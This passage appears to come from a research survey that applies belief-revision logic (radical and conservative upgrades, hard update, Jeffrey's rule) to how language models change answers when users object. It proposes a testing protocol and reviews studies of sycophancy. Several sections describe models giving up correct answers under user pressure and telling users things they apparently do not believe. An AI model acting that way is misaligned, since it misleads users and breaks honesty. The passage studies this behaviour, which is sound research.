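Repetition may still carry information. A user who says "It is Sydney" again after the model has disagreed shows that the disagreement did not change their mind. If the possible worlds include facts about the user, the second message makes a different claim from the first, so even an idempotent upgrade can change the plausibility order in response.

Suppose the model considers three possibilities, from most to least plausible:

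- The capital is Canberra, and the user is guessing.
- The capital is Canberra, and the user misremembers.
- The capital is Sydney, and the user has just checked.

The first "It is Sydney" is compatible with all three possibilities, so the model does not reorder them. When the user insists, the model infers that they are not guessing, since someone who was guessing would have backed down. A conservative upgrade with this information promotes the second possibility, and the model still answers "Canberra". It then asks the user to check, and the user insists again. The model now infers that the user has neither guessed nor misremembered, so it promotes the third possibility and answers "Sydney".

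Radical upgrades would produce the same answers. Both operations are idempotent, but the model still gives way at the third message because each message conveyed something new. Giving way is right only if people who insist really are more likely to have checked. If users who misremember are just as stubborn, the model's last inference is a mistake.

### Claims that count against their source

A user can thus gain credibility by insisting and lose it by being inconsistent. The operators represent neither effect because they hold trust fixed. If a model performs radical upgrades on a user's claims, it keeps doing so whatever the user says. By the second Darwiche–Pearl postulate, a user who says "It is Melbourne" and then "It is Sydney" leaves the model with the same beliefs as a user who says only "It is Sydney".

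Pacuit (2012), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic II*, questions whether it is rational to revise one's beliefs after every claim. An agent that hears p, then q, then not-p, then not-q could revise its beliefs four times, but it could also treat the sequence as evidence that the source is unreliable. He links this to the philosophical literature on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the quality of one's evidence.

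A user who reverses a claim may still be reliable. Bruno's cat can move, so he may have had good reason for both of his statements about where it was. Camargo likewise describes accepting a claim and later its negation as perfectly rational if the situation has changed. But the capital of Australia does not change in the middle of a conversation. If a user says "It is Sydney" and then "It is not Sydney", one of the two statements must be false, and the model can infer this without identifying which one.

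Rodenhäuser's mixtures, which let trust depend on what the hearer already believes, offer a way to use such an inference. A model could perform radical upgrades on the user's claims as long as it believes the user is reliable, and ignore them otherwise. The possible worlds would then have to specify both whether the user is reliable and which city is the capital, and the model would have to treat a contradiction as information about the user.

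No longer trusting the user would protect the model only from later claims. Suppose it starts with the order Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, and the user says "It is Sydney" and then "It is Melbourne". Under either upgrade, the order becomes Melbourne, Sydney, Canberra. If the model then stops trusting the user, it still believes that the capital is Melbourne, even though that belief came from someone it considers unreliable. To correct this, it would have to undo the effects of both claims, and as with a single claim, that requires a record of the earlier order.

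### True claims that never settle the matter

Most of the problems so far came from the user's mistakes and reversals, but a model may fail to reach the truth even if everything the user says is true. Suppose it wrongly ranks Sydney first, Melbourne second and Canberra last. The user says "It is not Sydney", then "It is not Melbourne", and keeps alternating.

With conservative upgrades, the first claim gives the order Melbourne, Sydney, Canberra. The second gives Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, which was the model's starting order. As long as the user alternates between the two claims, the model switches between two wrong answers, even though the claims together leave only Canberra. Idempotence does not prevent this, because it applies only when the same claim is repeated consecutively. Restrained upgrades have the same effect, since there are no ties.

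With radical upgrades, the first claim gives the ranking Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney, and the second gives Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne. The model now has the right answer, and repeating either claim won't change it.

In *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* (2011), Baltag and Smets describe a subtler cycle, first published in 2009, in which the user repeats a single true sentence. Their example concerns a pollster's beliefs about a voter. With cities instead of votes, the sentence is "Either it is Canberra, or you are wrong about whether it is Sydney".

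The model starts out believing the capital is Sydney. The sentence is then true in the Canberra and Melbourne worlds, and a conservative upgrade promotes Melbourne. Now the model believes the capital is not Sydney, so the same sentence is true in the Canberra and Sydney worlds, and a second conservative upgrade promotes Sydney again. The sentence is true every time the user says it, but the model never settles on an answer. Such a cycle requires a sentence about the model's own beliefs, because repeating a purely factual claim has no effect.

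Radical upgrades can't produce endless changes of this kind in the model's plain beliefs. Baltag and Smets prove that in any infinite sequence of true claims, radical upgrades on a finite order eventually stop changing what the agent believes, provided that each claim is true when the agent hears it. A short argument shows why:

1. If P is true, a radical upgrade moves no world above the actual one unless that world already ranked at least as high.
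2. It also moves every world outside P below the actual one. The set of worlds at least as plausible as the actual one can therefore shrink but never grow.
3. Since there are finitely many worlds, this set eventually stops shrinking. From then on, every claim must be true in all its members, because any world where a claim was false would drop out.
4. A radical upgrade doesn't change the order among worlds where the claim is true. The order within the set is now fixed, and so are the top worlds and the agent's beliefs.

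The first step also holds for conservative upgrades, but the second does not. A conservative upgrade leaves most of the worlds outside P where they were, so Sydney and Melbourne can keep swapping places above Canberra.

So a model that uses radical upgrades needs only a limited number of corrections. Each time it receives a true claim it believed false, all its top worlds permanently fall below the actual one. With three cities, this can happen at most twice. If the true claims together rule out every other possibility, the model's beliefs eventually match the whole truth, though it may never know this.

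Only plain beliefs are certain to settle. For example, the user could keep repeating a sentence about the model's conditional beliefs: "Either it is Canberra, or, if you learned for certain that it is not, you would be wrong about whether it is Sydney". After two radical upgrades, the model correctly ranks Canberra first. But each further repetition swaps Sydney and Melbourne below it, so the model's belief about which city it would be if not Canberra never settles.

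According to Baltag and Smets, the more an agent tries to preserve its old order, the harder it may be for the agent to get closer to the truth, even if it hears nothing false. Their guarantee for radical upgrades holds only if the claims are true, so it doesn't cover a user who is wrong. Smets points out that if claims can be false, even radical upgrades can go back and forth forever. If the user alternates between "It is Sydney" and "It is not Sydney", the model's answer alternates too, under either upgrade.

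## How could one tell which upgrade a language model has performed?

A language model that switches from "Canberra" to "Sydney" after an objection may have performed a hard update, a radical upgrade or a conservative one, because all three rank Sydney first. To tell them apart, we need to give the model a claim that is true in several possible worlds, such as "It is not Canberra", and then a supposition that rules out the new answer, such as "Suppose it is not Sydney".

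No published test of this kind seems to exist, and the closest work runs the operations outside the model. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tracks what a conversation has established. A language model sorts each utterance into one or more of eight types, and a symbolic engine applies the matching operations. "I see 401 errors" is classed as an observation and triggers a hard update, while "Could be a retry loop" is classed as a hypothesis and triggers a radical upgrade. The designers chose these operations, so the engine's behavior doesn't show how the language model's own answers would change after reading the same sentences.

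### A protocol

The following protocol is built from van Benthem's reduction laws, which derive each new conditional belief from old ones, but it is not an established procedure.

1. Choose a question with at least three possible answers, and list them in every prompt so that the set of worlds stays fixed.
2. In fresh conversations, ask the plain question, then ask about each pair of answers: "Suppose the capital is either Canberra or Melbourne. Which is it?" Repeat each question with different wordings, and work out the opening order from the replies.
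3. Start a new conversation, ask the plain question and let the model answer. Then deny its answer without proposing another: "It is not Canberra. I don't know which city it is."
4. After the model replies, make a separate copy of the conversation for each follow-up question, so that no answer can influence another.
5. In these copies, ask the plain question again and the questions under suppositions.
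6. Compare the answers with the predictions of each operation. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, since the model's reply to the objection may vary.
7. Run the whole test again with a neutral message, such as "Let me ask you again", in place of the objection.

Questions about pairs of worlds are enough to determine an order. Baltag and Smets (2008) point out in *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision* that one world ranks strictly above another exactly when an agent who learns that the actual world is one of the two believes it is the first. We have to measure the initial order because the predictions depend on it. For instance, a real model might rank Melbourne above Sydney because Australia's parliament met in Melbourne until 1927.

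The user admits ignorance in step 3 so that the model doesn't take the objection as a hint at Sydney. If it did, no later question could show which upgrade it had performed.

Parts of the protocol have precedents. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) elicits a model's belief in a separate context that contains the evidence but no actions or payoffs, and averages five answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in stated belief as a difference between the answers a model gives to a question in an empty context and in one that contains earlier text. The protocol makes the same comparison but adds suppositions to the question.

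One round of testing shows how the model responds to one claim. Only tests with other claims and topics would show whether it follows a fixed policy.

### What each operation predicts

The predictions below assume the opening order Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and the claim "It is not Canberra".

| Operation | New order | "Which city is it?" | "Suppose it is not Sydney." | "Suppose it is Canberra after all." |
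|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Semi-trust | Canberra = Sydney, Melbourne | undecided | Canberra | Canberra |
| Conservative upgrade | Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |
| Radical upgrade | Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra |
| Hard update | Sydney, Melbourne | Sydney | Melbourne | no world left |

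Asking the plain question separates semi-trust and no change from the other operations. If the model answers "Sydney", asking again under the supposition that the answer is not Sydney separates conservative upgrade from the two stronger operations. Restrained upgrade would give the same answers as conservative upgrade, because the opening order has no ties.

Adding "either" can spoil this question. "Suppose it is not Sydney *either*" sounds more natural after the objection, but it repeats the user's claim inside the supposition. A model that takes the word into account will rule out both Canberra and Sydney, and will answer "Melbourne" even after a conservative upgrade.

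With a longer list of cities, we can test the reduction laws without working out the whole order. Before the objection, we ask the model for its answer supposing the answer is not Sydney, and again supposing it is neither Canberra nor Sydney. After the objection, we repeat only the first question. If the model has performed a conservative upgrade, it should give the same answer to that question as before. If it has performed a radical upgrade or hard update, it should give the answer it earlier gave to the second question.

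Radical upgrade and hard update are harder to tell apart. They give the same answer under every supposition that is compatible with the user's claim, so only a supposition that contradicts the claim can distinguish them. "Suppose it is Canberra after all" contradicts the claim, but a model can answer "Canberra" just by repeating the word, whether or not a Canberra world remains in its order.

A fourth city helps distinguish a radical upgrade from a hard update. Suppose the model initially ranks the cities Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth, and the user says "It is Sydney or Melbourne". We then ask which city it would be if it were neither. After a radical upgrade the model should answer "Canberra", because the upgrade preserves the order between Canberra and Perth. The model may still name one of them after a hard update, but its old preference for Canberra should no longer affect the choice,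 because the update eliminates both cities. Equal numbers of replies for Canberra and Perth would also fit very radical revision, which keeps both cities but ties them. The clearest sign of a hard update would be a reply objecting that the user has already ruled out both.

True claims alone cannot distinguish hard updates from radical upgrades. If a series of factual claims can all be true together, hard updates leave only the worlds that fit all of them, and radical upgrades put those same worlds on top in the same order. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) also gives a single condition that characterizes the appropriate starting orders for both conditioning, its name for hard update, and lexicographic upgrade.

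### Does the model believe what it says?

A model may say "Sydney" to be agreeable while still ranking Canberra first. If it adopts the user's claim as a premise for the conversation, its answers will match the row for radical upgrade. When asked the question with no supposition, it names the highest-ranked city other than Canberra, which is Sydney. When asked to suppose that it is not Sydney, it combines this with the premise and says "Melbourne". When asked to suppose that it is Canberra, it drops the premise.

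The distinction depends on what makes a state a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes a simple argument that language models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. But a state can represent the world without being a belief. According to the paper, beliefs are distinctive because their standard of correctness is truth. So "Sydney" is a mistake if the model believes it, but not if the model has only adopted it as a premise for the user's sake, because a premise need not be true to serve its purpose.

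We can look for the difference between the two upgrades in what the model does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues (2026) ask a model to report its beliefs and, in a separate context with the same information, to choose an action. If the report contains everything relevant that the model used in choosing, then learning the action should not help someone who already has the report predict the truth any better. If it does help, the report left out something relevant that the model used.

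Suppose a model has deferred to a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. We could ask the model in one copy of the conversation which city is the capital, and in another ask it to choose a destination for someone who must reach the capital tomorrow. If it says "Sydney" but chooses Canberra, it still uses its old ranking to make choices. The statistical test needs many such questions, because each question has only one true answer.

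The model might also act deferentially, choosing Sydney because the user would expect it to. A task that rewards truth over approval, such as a quiz that someone will mark against an encyclopedia, reduces this problem. If the model writes "Canberra" on the quiz but still tells the user "Sydney", the simplest explanation is that it told the user something it did not believe. It might instead have reconsidered the question when it saw the quiz, but in that case the user's objection had not removed its grounds for answering "Canberra".

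### Does a language model have an order at all?

The protocol assumes that a model's answers fit some plausibility order. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating something inside a language model as a representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They draw on experiments showing the limits of relying on any one criterion. The questions about pairs test the coherence criterion, and the quiz tests the use criterion.

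The most favourable evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, including requests for probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out answers.

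For the most capable models, the prediction put two cases with different outcomes in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. Asking the best models for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all their other answers. Less capable models did much worse, and their decisions changed when the researchers described the same choice as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

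This is good evidence that capable models have something like a degree of belief, but every case had only two possible outcomes. With two worlds, radical and conservative upgrade always produce the same ranking, because putting one world first leaves the other second. The results don't show whether a model ranks its third choice consistently, and the upgrades can differ only when there are at least three worlds to rank.

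Inconsistency across conversations is a more serious problem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about future events and looked for *Dutch books*, sets of bets that each seem fair by the model's stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. For example, if a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, someone can sell it a bet on each for a total of 1.10, and it will win back at most 1. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, the answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

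Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent common representation to apply them to. If so, a model may work out its ranking during a conversation instead of starting with one. That would be a problem for step 2, which uses fresh conversations to keep the answers independent. We could ask about all the pairs in a single message, but the model may then make its answers agree only because it can see them together. Using both methods is worthwhile because, if they give the same order, we can be more confident that the objection acted on that order.

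The objection may also change the answers simply by adding text. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that coherence depends on the prompt and on how the answers are elicited, and that extra information can reduce it. In forecasts about shares, this information included the company's name and a news headline. Averaging up to five answers helped only modestly. Step 7 includes a neutral message to measure how much the answers change when the user has made no claim about the capital.

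Three cities provide only a weak test of whether an order exists. They form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of answers, and six of them fit an order without ties. A model that chose at random would therefore pass three times out of four. With five cities there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, but only 120 of them fit an order without ties, so random answers would pass about 12% of the time.

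A model with a stable ranking may sometimes give an answer that contradicts it, so requiring perfect consistency would be too strict. Smolin and Wilder's method suggests a better standard. Three cities can be ranked in thirteen ways, counting ties. We can choose the ranking that best fits half of a model's answers and test how well it predicts the other half. If no ranking predicts them better than chance, we should conclude that the operators do not apply to this model and question, rather than that one of them fits badly.

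An order may be easier to find than accurate probabilities. In another experiment, Filbry and colleagues invented eight classes of protein and gave models the exact probabilities needed to identify a protein's class from test results. Newer models that answered without reasoning first often named the most likely class correctly but gave it far too much or too little probability. With reasoning, they came close to the exact figures. Because the researchers supplied all the probabilities, the experiment shows that the models could calculate but doesn't show whether they held stable opinions of their own.

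Researchers came closer to testing those opinions with a version of Twenty Questions, in which they compared each model's beliefs about a hidden animal with what followed from its own judgements about each answer. With reasoning enabled, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The protocol should therefore allow reasoning both before and after the objection.

### The conversation stays in context

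A plausibility order is supposed to contain everything that determines the agent's later beliefs. When a language model answers a later question, it can also consult the text of the conversation, including its first answer, the user's objection and its reply. Two models with the same plausibility order may therefore answer differently if their conversations differ.

Asking the follow-up questions in a new conversation would not help. A conversation does not change the model's weights, so unless the system stores memories, a new one begins as if the user had never objected. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, defined by its weights, from an instance, which is the model together with the text in its context. The deference exists only while that text is there, so the upgrades can only describe a change in an instance.

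The text a model has already written can affect its later answers even when no user is pressing it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The model's reply to the objection could have a similar effect, since an elaborate apology and a bare "Sydney" may lead to different answers later. All the follow-up questions in one round should therefore be asked after copies of the same reply.

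We can also test whether the order is a sufficient description by comparing conversations that should produce the same order. If a model performs radical upgrades, a user who says "It is Sydney" and then "It is not Sydney" should leave it with the same order as a user who says only "It is not Sydney". If it performs conservative upgrades, "It is Sydney" and "It is not Canberra" should have the same result when starting from the example's opening order. A systematic difference in the later answers would mean that either the model performs a different operation from the one we assumed or it uses something the order leaves out, such as one user's self-contradiction.

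If the answers do not differ, we can treat the order as a summary of the conversation, at least for the questions we asked. We could still use the operator to predict the model's answers even if the model does not store a ranking anywhere.

### When a supposition sounds like a hint

After the model has answered "Sydney", it may treat the question "Suppose it is not Sydney. Which city is it?" as another objection. It would then accept a new claim instead of reasoning from a supposition.

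This misreading usually doesn't change the immediate answer, because the model names the same city whether it accepts a claim or only supposes it. It affects only what comes afterwards, and it cannot affect the other questions because each has its own copy of the conversation.

The test can give the wrong result if the model infers more from the supposition than it contains. For example, the model might reason that a user who has rejected Canberra and now seems to be rejecting Sydney perhaps has Melbourne in mind. It will then answer "Melbourne" even after a conservative upgrade, so the test will wrongly indicate a radical one.

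Asking the plain question again at the end of the same copy helps show whether the model took the supposition as information. If it only supposed that the answer was not Sydney, it should return to "Sydney" rather than keep its new answer. We can also present the supposition without rejecting anything, for example by saying that a quiz offers only Canberra and Melbourne as options and one of them is right.

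The form of the question also matters because a model's judgement of a conditional sentence may not match its conditional belief. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) uses prompts for three kinds of judgement: how probable a sentence is on a given assumption, how probable a whole conditional is (such as "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned"), and how acceptable the conditional is. Only the first kind of prompt elicits a conditional belief directly. A model might rate "If it is not Sydney, it is Melbourne" as an odd thing to say and still rank Melbourne as the best remaining answer.

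### From probabilities to an order

We could ask the model how probable each city is, instead of which one it would choose. Suppose it assigns 0.7 to Canberra, 0.2 to Sydney and 0.1 to Melbourne. Ranking the cities by probability gives the order Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne.

The ranking doesn't record how far apart the probabilities are. Probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would also put Canberra first, and the model would then count as believing that the capital is Canberra while considering this probably false. The ranking also depends on how finely we divide the worlds. Suppose the model gives Canberra 0.4, Sydney 0.35 and Melbourne 0.25, and we then distinguish worlds where the capital has moved from worlds where it has not.

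| City | Capital has moved | Capital has not moved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sydney | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The most probable single world is now one in which the capital is Sydney, although Canberra is still the most probable city.

Requiring a high probability for belief does not solve the problem, as Baltag and Smets explain with the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that is enough for belief, an agent believes that each ticket will lose. In this logic, an agent who believes several things also believes that they are all true together, so the agent believes that no ticket will win, even though one must. For any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery creates the same problem.

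Baltag and Smets therefore identify belief with probability 1. Ordinary probability theory then cannot describe a change of mind. If the model believes that the capital is Canberra, "It is not Canberra" has probability 0, and conditioning on it means dividing by zero. Baltag and Smets avoid this by taking conditional probabilities as basic, following Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi. The probability that the capital is Sydney, given "It is not Canberra", is then well defined even if the model is certain of Canberra.

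On this approach, one city ranks strictly above another if it has probability 1 given that the capital is one of the two. This gives a proper plausibility order, but a language model's probabilities may seldom meet the condition. If three cities have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, no city has probability 1 when compared with another, so all three tie and the model believes only that the capital is one of them. Ranking by probability is more practical for actual models, as long as we do not assume the model is sure of the top city.

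The approach also provides a numerical test of coherence, because the probabilities for neighbouring pairs, if none is 0, fix all the others. In the example, Canberra has a probability of 7/9 against Sydney, and Sydney has 2/3 against Melbourne, so Canberra should have 7/8 against Melbourne. If we ask the model about that pair separately and it gives 60%, its answers do not come from one set of probabilities.

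### Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule

Hard update corresponds to *conditioning*, the standard way of updating probabilities on something learned for certain. Conditioning on "It is not Canberra" reduces Canberra's probability to 0, and no further conditioning can raise it. The other cities' probabilities scale up in proportion, so Sydney rises to 2/3 and Melbourne to 1/3. Their order stays the same, as it does after a hard update.

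For information that falls short of certainty, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule. The information changes the probability of P to some new value q, and the probability of any other claim R becomes

new(R) = q × old(R | P) + (1 − q) × old(R | not-P).

The proportions among the P-worlds stay the same, and so do those among the other worlds. Conditioning is the special case in which q is 1. If the initial probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, different values of q for "It is not Canberra" produce every order in the table of predictions.

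| New probability of "It is not Canberra" | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Same order as after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | no change |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | semi-trust |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | conservative upgrade |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | radical upgrade |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | hard update |

As with the additive policy of Lorini and colleagues, a single rule can therefore look like different upgrades for different users.

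If every world has nonzero probability, Jeffrey's rule can always reproduce the order a radical upgrade gives, because a high enough q puts all the P-worlds above all the others. It can't always reproduce a conservative upgrade when applied to the user's whole claim. Suppose the probabilities are Canberra 0.5, Sydney 0.2, Perth 0.16 and Melbourne 0.14, and the user says "It is Sydney or Melbourne". To lift Sydney above Canberra, the rule must multiply Sydney's probability relative to Canberra's by more than 2.5. Melbourne rises by the same factor relative to Perth and overtakes it, whereas a conservative upgrade would leave Melbourne last. The rule can reproduce the conservative order only if we apply it to the narrower claim "It is Sydney".

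Probabilities can thus distinguish changes that produce the same order. In the three-city example, Sydney starts out twice as probable as Melbourne. If the model has accepted "It is not Canberra" by Jeffrey's rule, Sydney will still be twice as probable as Melbourne, whatever the value of q. If the objection has promoted Sydney alone, for example to 0.5, Canberra falls to about 0.44 and Melbourne to about 0.06, making Sydney eight times as probable as Melbourne. Both changes can give the order Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, but only the second singles out the best city that fits the claim, as a conservative upgrade does.

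Probabilities are less useful for distinguishing a hard update from a strong radical upgrade. A model that reports 0% for Canberra may have ruled it out or rounded down a small probability. Filbry and colleagues replace any probability below one in a million with one in a million before they compare a model's answers with the correct ones, which in effect treats a deleted possibility as a very implausible one. A supposition that contradicts the user's claim would again provide better evidence, because a model that has only demoted Canberra and Perth should still rank one above the other.

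## What do experiments on language models show about the kind of shift?

No published study appears to have fitted radical upgrade, conservative upgrade or any other named iterated-revision operator to a language model's answers. The conversation tracker of He and colleagues applies upgrades outside the model. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) uses lexicographic revision to describe how a system learns, not how a trained language model responds to a user.

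Researchers have measured several effects that can be predicted from these operations, such as whether it matters who makes the claim and whether the model returns to its first answer after the claim is withdrawn. None of them set out to choose between the operations, so matching their results to a hard update, an upgrade, semi-trust or mere assertion requires interpretation. In most of the experiments, the user also names a particular wrong answer, and radical and conservative upgrade often give the same result for claims of that kind.

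### A test of the postulates

*AGM-Bench*, a set of 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios, is the closest thing to a direct test of the theory. It covers six classical postulates (Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and Preservation) and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision. Seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation.

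Inclusion forbids an agent from concluding more than its old beliefs and the new claim together imply. Preservation, as the benchmark uses it, requires unrelated beliefs to remain unchanged. A model that learns that Perth is on the west coast should not conclude anything about the population of Melbourne, and should not stop believing that Canberra is the capital.

The high rate of Success counts against both semi-trust and ignoring the source, since neither makes an agent believe what it hears. But a model may accept any premise of a logic problem and still resist a user who contradicts it about geography.

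The violations are harder to reconcile with the theory. If a claim is compatible with what an agent already believes, hard update and both upgrades leave the agent believing exactly what its old beliefs and the claim together imply. All three operations therefore satisfy Inclusion and keep every old belief in such cases. A model that systematically breaks these rules is not performing any of the three, or has no stable order to perform them on.

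Even perfect scores would not have shown which upgrade a model uses, because both upgrades satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) describes natural (conservative) and lexicographic (radical) revision as the opposite extremes of what the postulates allow.

When the scenarios involved several revisions, the models in *AGM-Bench* showed both "belief inertia" (retaining retracted information) and "collateral damage" (giving up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect). Similar errors appear in Liberatore's stories about Bruno's cat, where radical upgrade wrongly kept the belief in a cat under the truck and conservative upgrade wrongly dropped the meowing. So inertia looks like a radical upgrade if the model keeps a conclusion drawn from the retracted claim. If it keeps the retracted claim itself, neither upgrade fits, because both make the agent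 believe the retraction. A hard update on that claim could explain this, since it leaves no world in which the retraction is true.

Collateral damage looks more like the effect of a conservative upgrade, but that depends on the initial plausibility order. If a model's second most plausible world differs from the first in several unrelated ways, any of the operations will change several beliefs at once when the first world is no longer the most plausible.

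The models trained to reason did better than the others on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. A model's reaction to one claim may therefore not reliably predict its reaction to several.

### Does it matter who makes the claim?

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a claim from the effect of its speaker. They asked models how probable an outcome was, given a piece of evidence, in three conditions. The neutral prompt gave the evidence without anyone's opinion. The third-party prompt added that someone with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and the user prompt replaced that name with "I". The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given culture.

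The study measures shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which keeps changes near 0 and 1 comparable with changes in the middle. The table gives the average shift from the neutral to the third-party prompt and the further shift from the third-party to the user prompt. The last column applies this further shift to a probability of 50%.

| Model | Third party | User, beyond third party | 50% would become |
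|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

The user's extra effect was statistically significant in all six models, and stayed significant when the researchers sampled five answers instead of one. It was large in the two smallest models and slight in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini shifted far more because somebody held the opinion than because that person was the user.

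A shift of this kind resembles one of Rodenhäuser's dynamic attitudes, which are tied to a source. If "Emma believes it" and "I believe it" affect a model differently from the same starting point, the model must be applying different operations to the two speakers, or one operation with different strengths. But a policy would require the model to treat the user the same way from one claim to the next, and an average over three tasks doesn't show that.

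The design cannot show whether a model performs a radical or a conservative upgrade, because the two coincide when a question has only two outcomes. A move from 60% to 62% does not change the order of the outcomes, so only a numerical policy, such as the compensatory policy of Lorini and colleagues, can represent it. Atwell and colleagues also treat the stated probabilities as behavioural commitments rather than reports of an internal state, so the model may be asserting a new probability without having changed its belief.

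They also compared each answer with the one that Bayes' rule gives for the model's own probabilities. When a model had already overreacted to the evidence and then moved further towards the user, its error usually grew. When it had underreacted, the user's opinion usually brought its answer closer to the Bayesian one, though the model had no good reason to move.

Newer models' answers also depend on who makes a claim, and they follow apparently credible sources more than the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently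 credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. They also followed a source more when the prompt said it had been right more often in the past.

This looks like a ranking of sources by trust, with the user fairly low. The researchers also tested prompts in which the user and an external source supported different wrong options. Models that changed their answer usually sided with the more trustworthy source. Upgrades applied one after another would favour whichever claim came last. So unless the order of the claims explains the result, it fits a policy of weighing sources against each other better than it fits either upgrade.

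In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a similar ranking with true information. They tested four open-weight models, and when a model got a question wrong, they gave it a passage supporting the correct answer, presented either as "a reference note" or as something the user thinks. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 60.7% of its errors after the note and 53.9% after the same words from the user. Qwen3 8B corrected 53.7% and 40.0% respectively. A model that gives too much weight to a user's bare opinion can thus still give too little to good evidence from the user.

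### Objections that name no alternative

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compares bare objections with messages that name an answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received one of several follow-ups.

| The user's message | Correct answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
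| states a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| disputes the answer and states a wrong one | 30 | 0 |
| states the correct answer | 10 | 57 |

Tran interprets the bare objection as adding randomness rather than producing an update, because it changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. But we should expect an upgrade to do the same, with many losses and few repairs. Any operation that accepts "that's wrong" turns every correct answer into a wrong one, and repairs a wrong answer only if the model's second choice is right. To tell an upgrade from noise, we would have to ask for the model's second choice beforehand and check whether the model switches to it after the objection.

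Two results in the table do count against a simple upgrade. First, the model kept 48 of its 119 correct answers after the bare objection, whereas an upgrade would have displaced all of them. Second, a wrong answer from the user displaced more correct answers on its own than when combined with a challenge. A user who says "It is Sydney" already implies that "Canberra" is wrong, so both messages rule out the same cities, and an operator defined on sets of worlds must give the same result for both. The model may have inferred something about the user from the wording, but then the worlds would have to include facts about the user as well as the question.

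Some of the answer changes that follow an objection happen because the model has to answer again. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and explicit false pressure changed 15–34%. "Are you sure?" contains no claim about the world, so none of the operations applies to it, though it may still hint that the user has doubts.

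A model can give up a correct answer without adopting another. If it replies "I may be mistaken, I'm not certain", it has moved towards semi-trust or contraction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) counts these retreats separately from answer flips, and reports that combining the two can reverse the outcome of a comparison. The researchers looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to giving way. Removing it from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced answer flips by 4.8 percentage points, about 27% of the original rate, but hardly affected the rate of retreats. On the operator reading, accepting the user's claim and merely losing confidence would be partly separate processes in that model, rather than stronger and weaker forms of the same process.

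### Does the first answer return after a withdrawal?

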